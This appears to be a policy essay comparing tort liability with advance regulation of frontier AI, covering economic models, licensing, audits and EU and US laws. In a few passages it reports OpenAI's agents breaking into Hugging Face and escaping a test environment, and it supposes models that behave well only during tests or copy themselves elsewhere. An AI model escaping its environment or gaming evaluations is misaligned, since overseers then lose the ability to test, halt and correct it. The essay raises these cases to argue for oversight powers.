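Liability is usually cheaper to run than inspection, because courts do nothing until someone is hurt, whereas inspectors must be paid every year even if nothing goes wrong. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so inspecting them would cost little compared with the potential harm. In the example, moving the $150 billion developer from no care to full care on the more dangerous model saves society $6 billion per release, enough to pay many inspectors.

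### Why the two usually work better together

Shavell shows that a regulator can often set a lower standard if firms also face lawsuits. In his example, a firm could do anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and only the firm knows the figure. Without lawsuits, the regulator should require each firm to spend $86.12 on care. That amount is right for a firm that could do the average harm, $55,000, but too much for safer firms and too little for more dangerous ones.

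If firms are also liable, the more dangerous ones will spend more on safety than the rule requires, so the regulator can require less of the safer ones. How much less depends on the firms' assets and how often victims sue.

| Each firm's assets | Chance that victims sue | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that spend only what the standard requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
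| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm do more than the standard requires, so adding it changes nothing. Shavell's proof implies that liability is sure to help if the chance of a lawsuit times the firm's assets is more than the average harm. For a developer worth $1.1 trillion with an even chance of facing a lawsuit, the product is $550 billion. Adding liability would therefore still improve on regulation alone if the average harm from the developer's models were $300 billion. It would add almost nothing against a $13.7 trillion epidemic.

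One reason to keep liability, even when regulation has to deal with the epidemic, is that the same developer's models can also cause smaller accidents. Van der Merwe and colleagues give another reason, which is that American courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that ignores a rule risks damages as well as a fine. This matters most for rules that regulators find hard to check. Obeying the rules is usually evidence of care but not a complete defence.

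### Acemoglu and Lensman on waiting

Two economic models address when to allow a new technology at all, a question Shavell left out. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back, and the damage they suffer is proportional to how capable the technology has become. As long as nothing goes wrong, people gradually come to believe that the technology is safe.

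A sector should switch when

*yearly gain from switching > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × (lost output of the old technology + net damage from the new one)*

where the last bracket adds up all future years, discounted to today.

Suppose the old technology produces $100 billion a year and doesn't improve, and the new one produces $110 billion. The new technology has a 10% chance of being the disastrous kind, in which case disaster arrives at a rate of 5% a year. When disaster arrives, a sector using the technology has a 50% chance of being stuck with it, with damage three times the sector's output. The discount rate is 5%. The sector should wait about four and a half years before adopting the new technology if it improves by 2% a year, and more than eight and a half years if it improves by 4%.

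A sector should wait longer to adopt a technology that is improving faster, because being stuck with it does more damage as it gets more powerful. With fast growth, most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them. Sectors where the technology could do the least harm should adopt it first, and adoption should usually speed up as the fear of disaster fades.

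Private firms adopt a risky technology too quickly because they pay for only part of the damage it causes, and a judgment-proof developer is an extreme case. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a separate tax for each sector would correct the pace of adoption. If the government can't tax sectors differently, it can still help by banning the technology from the most dangerous ones until the risk falls.

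These results assume that some sectors can't go back after adopting the technology, and that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use it. If every sector could go back, the right-hand side of the condition would be zero and each should adopt as soon as the new technology was better. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled the case where people learn about the danger by using the technology, and found that this can justify faster adoption if adoption is reversible. He also finds that liability does better than advance restrictions in many settings.

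Some effects of AI are harder to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a chatbot from schools, though with difficulty, but nobody can recall published weights or an engineered virus. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society can trade damage against output dollar for dollar, which makes little sense for extinction. Their case for waiting is therefore more useful for deciding when to put AI in charge of hospitals or power grids than for deciding whether to train a model that might kill everyone.

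### Testing first, when developers are too optimistic

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies one developer over two periods. In the first, the developer can release its model to everyone or test it on a limited group. In the second, it decides whether to release the model more widely. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the model is. For instance, if a test on a million people would certainly reveal the danger, a test on 250,000 might have a 50% chance of doing so.

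They assume that the developer is more optimistic than everyone else about the harm, and that the regulator can't observe how optimistic it is. Under these assumptions, a system of damages or taxes fails. Suppose the regulator puts the chance of a $1,000 billion harm at 1% and the developer puts it at 0.1%. The developer will expect to pay $1 billion in damages when it should expect to pay $10 billion, even if it could pay the whole $1,000 billion. The regulator could multiply the damages by ten, but a second developer that agreed with the regulator about the risk would then expect to pay $100 billion and might abandon a model worth having.

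Their solution has two stages. The regulator first either allows the release or requires a limited test. If there is a test, the regulator uses the result to decide whether to allow a wider release or withdraw the AI model. In their theoretical model, this gives the best possible outcome because the developer's private opinion no longer matters. They compare it to the "sandboxes" in which financial regulators let firms try products on a few customers. They also cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to release Claude Mythos only to a restricted group at first.

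An earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), reached a conclusion closer to Shavell's. It found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone. Testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even if developers had limited liability. The later version has a better-designed approval process and leaves out the fixed cost of testing, so the two versions together don't show that approval makes liability unnecessary in practice.

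Both periods also rest on a convenient assumption about harm. In the 2026 version, harm to outsiders grows in proportion to the number of users, so a test on 1% of the population does about 1% of the damage. That may be true of misinformation, but not of a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because one malicious tester is enough. Testing such a model requires trusted testers and a secure laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so regulators would have to supervise testing as well as release.

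### What advance control involves, and how it fails

A regulator can control a developer in advance mainly by issuing licences, requiring tests, ordering audits and halting work. Most real systems combine these powers, because a regulator needs evidence to make sound licensing decisions and the authority to act on test results.

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. The best-known success of licensing is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) handling of thalidomide. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries, but few Americans took it. Suing the manufacturer afterwards could not have protected Americans as well.

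Kelsey knew what evidence to ask for, but an official judging a frontier model often won't, and could refuse a safe model or approve a dangerous one. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) adds that approval gives a company little reason to keep improving safety once it has the licence. Approval can also delay a model's benefits. If a model would bring society $20 billion of benefits a year, a six-month wait could cost about $10 billion, as much as the expected harm from releasing the earlier example's model with no care at all.

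A required test gives the regulator evidence, but the developer may learn to pass it without making its product safer. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit. An AI model might also behave well only during tests, even if no one at the developer intended it. Outside testers can vary the tests, keep them secret and repeat them after release.

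An auditor checks whether a developer does what it claims. Auditors can examine things a one-off test would miss, such as who can copy the model's weights or whether managers overruled a safety team. But they may go easy on a client that pays them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after years of false accounts. A regulator can reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor, billing developers for the audit and banning the auditor from doing other work for them.

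A regulator's most important power for preventing a catastrophe is the power to halt. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. There had been no accident, so nobody could have sued for damages. An AI regulator with the same power could stop a training run after its agents escaped a test environment. It would need to hear about the escape quickly, because stopping the run would come too late if the agents had already copied themselves elsewhere. Ordering a model's withdrawal also becomes harder once hospitals and banks depend on it, since switching it off would itself cause harm.

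Developers could avoid all four kinds of control by moving abroad, or by keeping a training run just below the size at which the rules apply. Large developers can also influence the regulator. They employ most of the experts it would want to hire, and they may benefit from rules that are too expensive for small rivals. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are harder to influence because a company would have to sway many judges and juries in different states, although it can also lobby legislatures to change the law.

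### Should liability or regulation come first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They want lawsuits to fill the gap until regulation exists and to support it afterwards. They value tort law because it applies to new technology before new rules are written and can push companies to do more than regulators require. They doubt it can be the main safeguard because cases take years, most settle before a judge clarifies the law, and no company can be made to pay more than it is worth.

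Negligence liability can discourage a developer from looking for danger, because investigating a risk creates documents that a victim's lawyer can use against the company. Regulators can require the investigation anyway. Legislators could also let the company cite the investigation as proof of care, or make the company strictly liable so that ignorance of the risk wouldn't help it.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would put liability first because it charges developers for the risks they impose on others. He thinks regulators can make companies adopt known safety practices but are poor at making them discover the new ones AI needs most. He expects negligence law to have the same weakness, because courts would ask whether a developer followed standard practice, not whether it should have built that kind of system.

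Weil also rejects the nuclear industry as a model. He blames prescriptive rules for almost stopping the construction of American reactors, and says engineers at least know how to make a reactor safe. For AI, he thinks no set of rules could guarantee safety short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. But if nobody knows how to make such a model safe, a developer facing damages doesn't know either, while an official can refuse permission without knowing how.

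Weil argues more convincingly that, because experts differ so much about AI risk, legislators may never agree on how strict the rules should be, whereas a liability law can simply charge developers for whatever harm occurs. Such a law doesn't need a consensus, but the model by Guerreiro and colleagues implies that it deters the most optimistic developers least. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, which would give a more cautious insurer a say in the release, but private insurers probably won't cover much above $50 billion.

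The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Weil would accept some rules on publishing weights and on protecting models from foreign spies, which companies may be unable to do alone. They mainly disagree about how many catastrophes would come without warning. Liability can do much to prevent catastrophes if nearly all of them would follow smaller accidents for which victims can sue, but if many would not, a regulator needs the power to stop those.

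Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, doubts liability for a different reason. He thinks American software has flourished partly because its makers are hard to sue, and worries that courts could make AI developers easier to sue without any legislator voting for the change. He suggests that developers accept a regulator, or follow industry standards, in return for protection from lawsuits. For ordinary commercial uses, he imagines AI systems negotiating contracts that settle in advance who pays for which mistakes. A reader objected that bystanders never agreed to a contract, and that the developer could prevent their injuries far more easily than they could.

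Ball, who doesn't claim that contracts would handle catastrophes, thinks liability deters them only weakly because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. He suggests narrow technical standards or collective insurance like the nuclear industry's. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of replacing lawsuits with standards. A developer protected from lawsuits has less reason to do more than the standard requires, and today's AI safety standards are new and may be wrong.

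The main flaw of Illinois SB 3444 is that it would remove liability where the threat of damages still deters developers. A safe harbour should instead protect developers only from damages above a very high sum, and only if they have passed independent tests.

### Laws and bills that act in advance

The European Union has stronger powers over general-purpose models than any American state. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when it trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois SB 3444. The developer must also test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, ask a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and fine a developer that refuses. Developers don't need the Commission's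 approval before a release, so its authority is closer to a power to halt than to a licensing system.

The fine can reach 3% of worldwide sales. A developer with $60 billion in sales could owe $1.8 billion, less than the $3 billion that full care costs in the example, so it might prefer to pay the fine. Losing the European market would hurt it much more. The Act gives victims no claim for damages, but the EU's product liability directive lets a court presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.

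California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of its 2025 frontier AI law, a trivial amount for the largest developers. The duties in Illinois SB 315 would not by themselves block a release.

Two California bills deal with who checks AI models. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let private organisations certify models under state supervision. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that had it would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This resembles Ball's compromise, and the danger is that the organisations would be lenient to win developers' business. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and rules to keep them independent. It wouldn't require developers to hire an auditor, so it would matter only alongside a law that did.

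| Law or bill | Does it act before harm? | What can it stop? | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with tests and risk reduction | A model on the European market | No claim for damages, but a breach may help victims prove a defect |
| California's 2025 law and New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with safety plans | Nothing directly, though the state can fine developers | Victims can still sue under ordinary law |
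| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with risk assessments | Nothing through those duties alone | A breach could help victims show carelessness |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Only if the developer seeks certification | A certificate, but not a release | Some protection for certified developers |
| California AB 1405 | Indirectly, with rules for auditors | Nothing | No direct effect |

None of these laws or bills requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. European regulators' powers come closest, but a model kept inside a company outside Europe, as OpenAI's escaped agents were, may never be on the European market, where those powers apply.

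### Which instrument for which harm

The right combination depends less on the size of the harm than on its size compared with what the responsible firm can lose.

| Harm | Main instrument | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the firm and its insurers can pay | Liability | Compulsory insurance for firms with few assets |
| Up to the value of the whole company | Liability and regulation together | Tests before release, and money set aside for victims |
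| More than the company is worth, with courts still working | Regulation, including the power to refuse a release | An industry pool or government backstop to pay victims |
| Extinction or the loss of working courts | Regulation, including the power to stop training | Fees before training, and punitive damages for smaller accidents with the same cause |

For Anthropic, the first row ends at about $200 billion and the second at about $1 trillion. For a start-up worth $1 billion, any harm above $1 billion falls in the third row, so the start-up may need a licence for work that a richer firm could do under the threat of damages alone. Exempting small developers from the rules because of their size would therefore be a mistake if their models are as dangerous as those of large developers.

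Regulation is needed at a lower level of harm than the table suggests if victims would struggle to trace the harm to the developer, as with an epidemic, or if the developer can't undo the decision, as when it publishes a model's weights. The same is true if the harm would probably arrive without smaller accidents first, or if a government agency with legal immunity runs the model.

Regulation should replace liability as the main control only if the regulator can learn enough to do the job. At a minimum, it needs access to unreleased models, staff who can test them and the legal power to act on a bad result. While legislators build an agency that has these, they can still use strict liability, insurance and incident reporting for harms that a company can pay for. Those tools would not work for a model that could plausibly end the legal system, so the regulator needs the power to refuse permission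 to train it even before knowing precisely how dangerous it would be.
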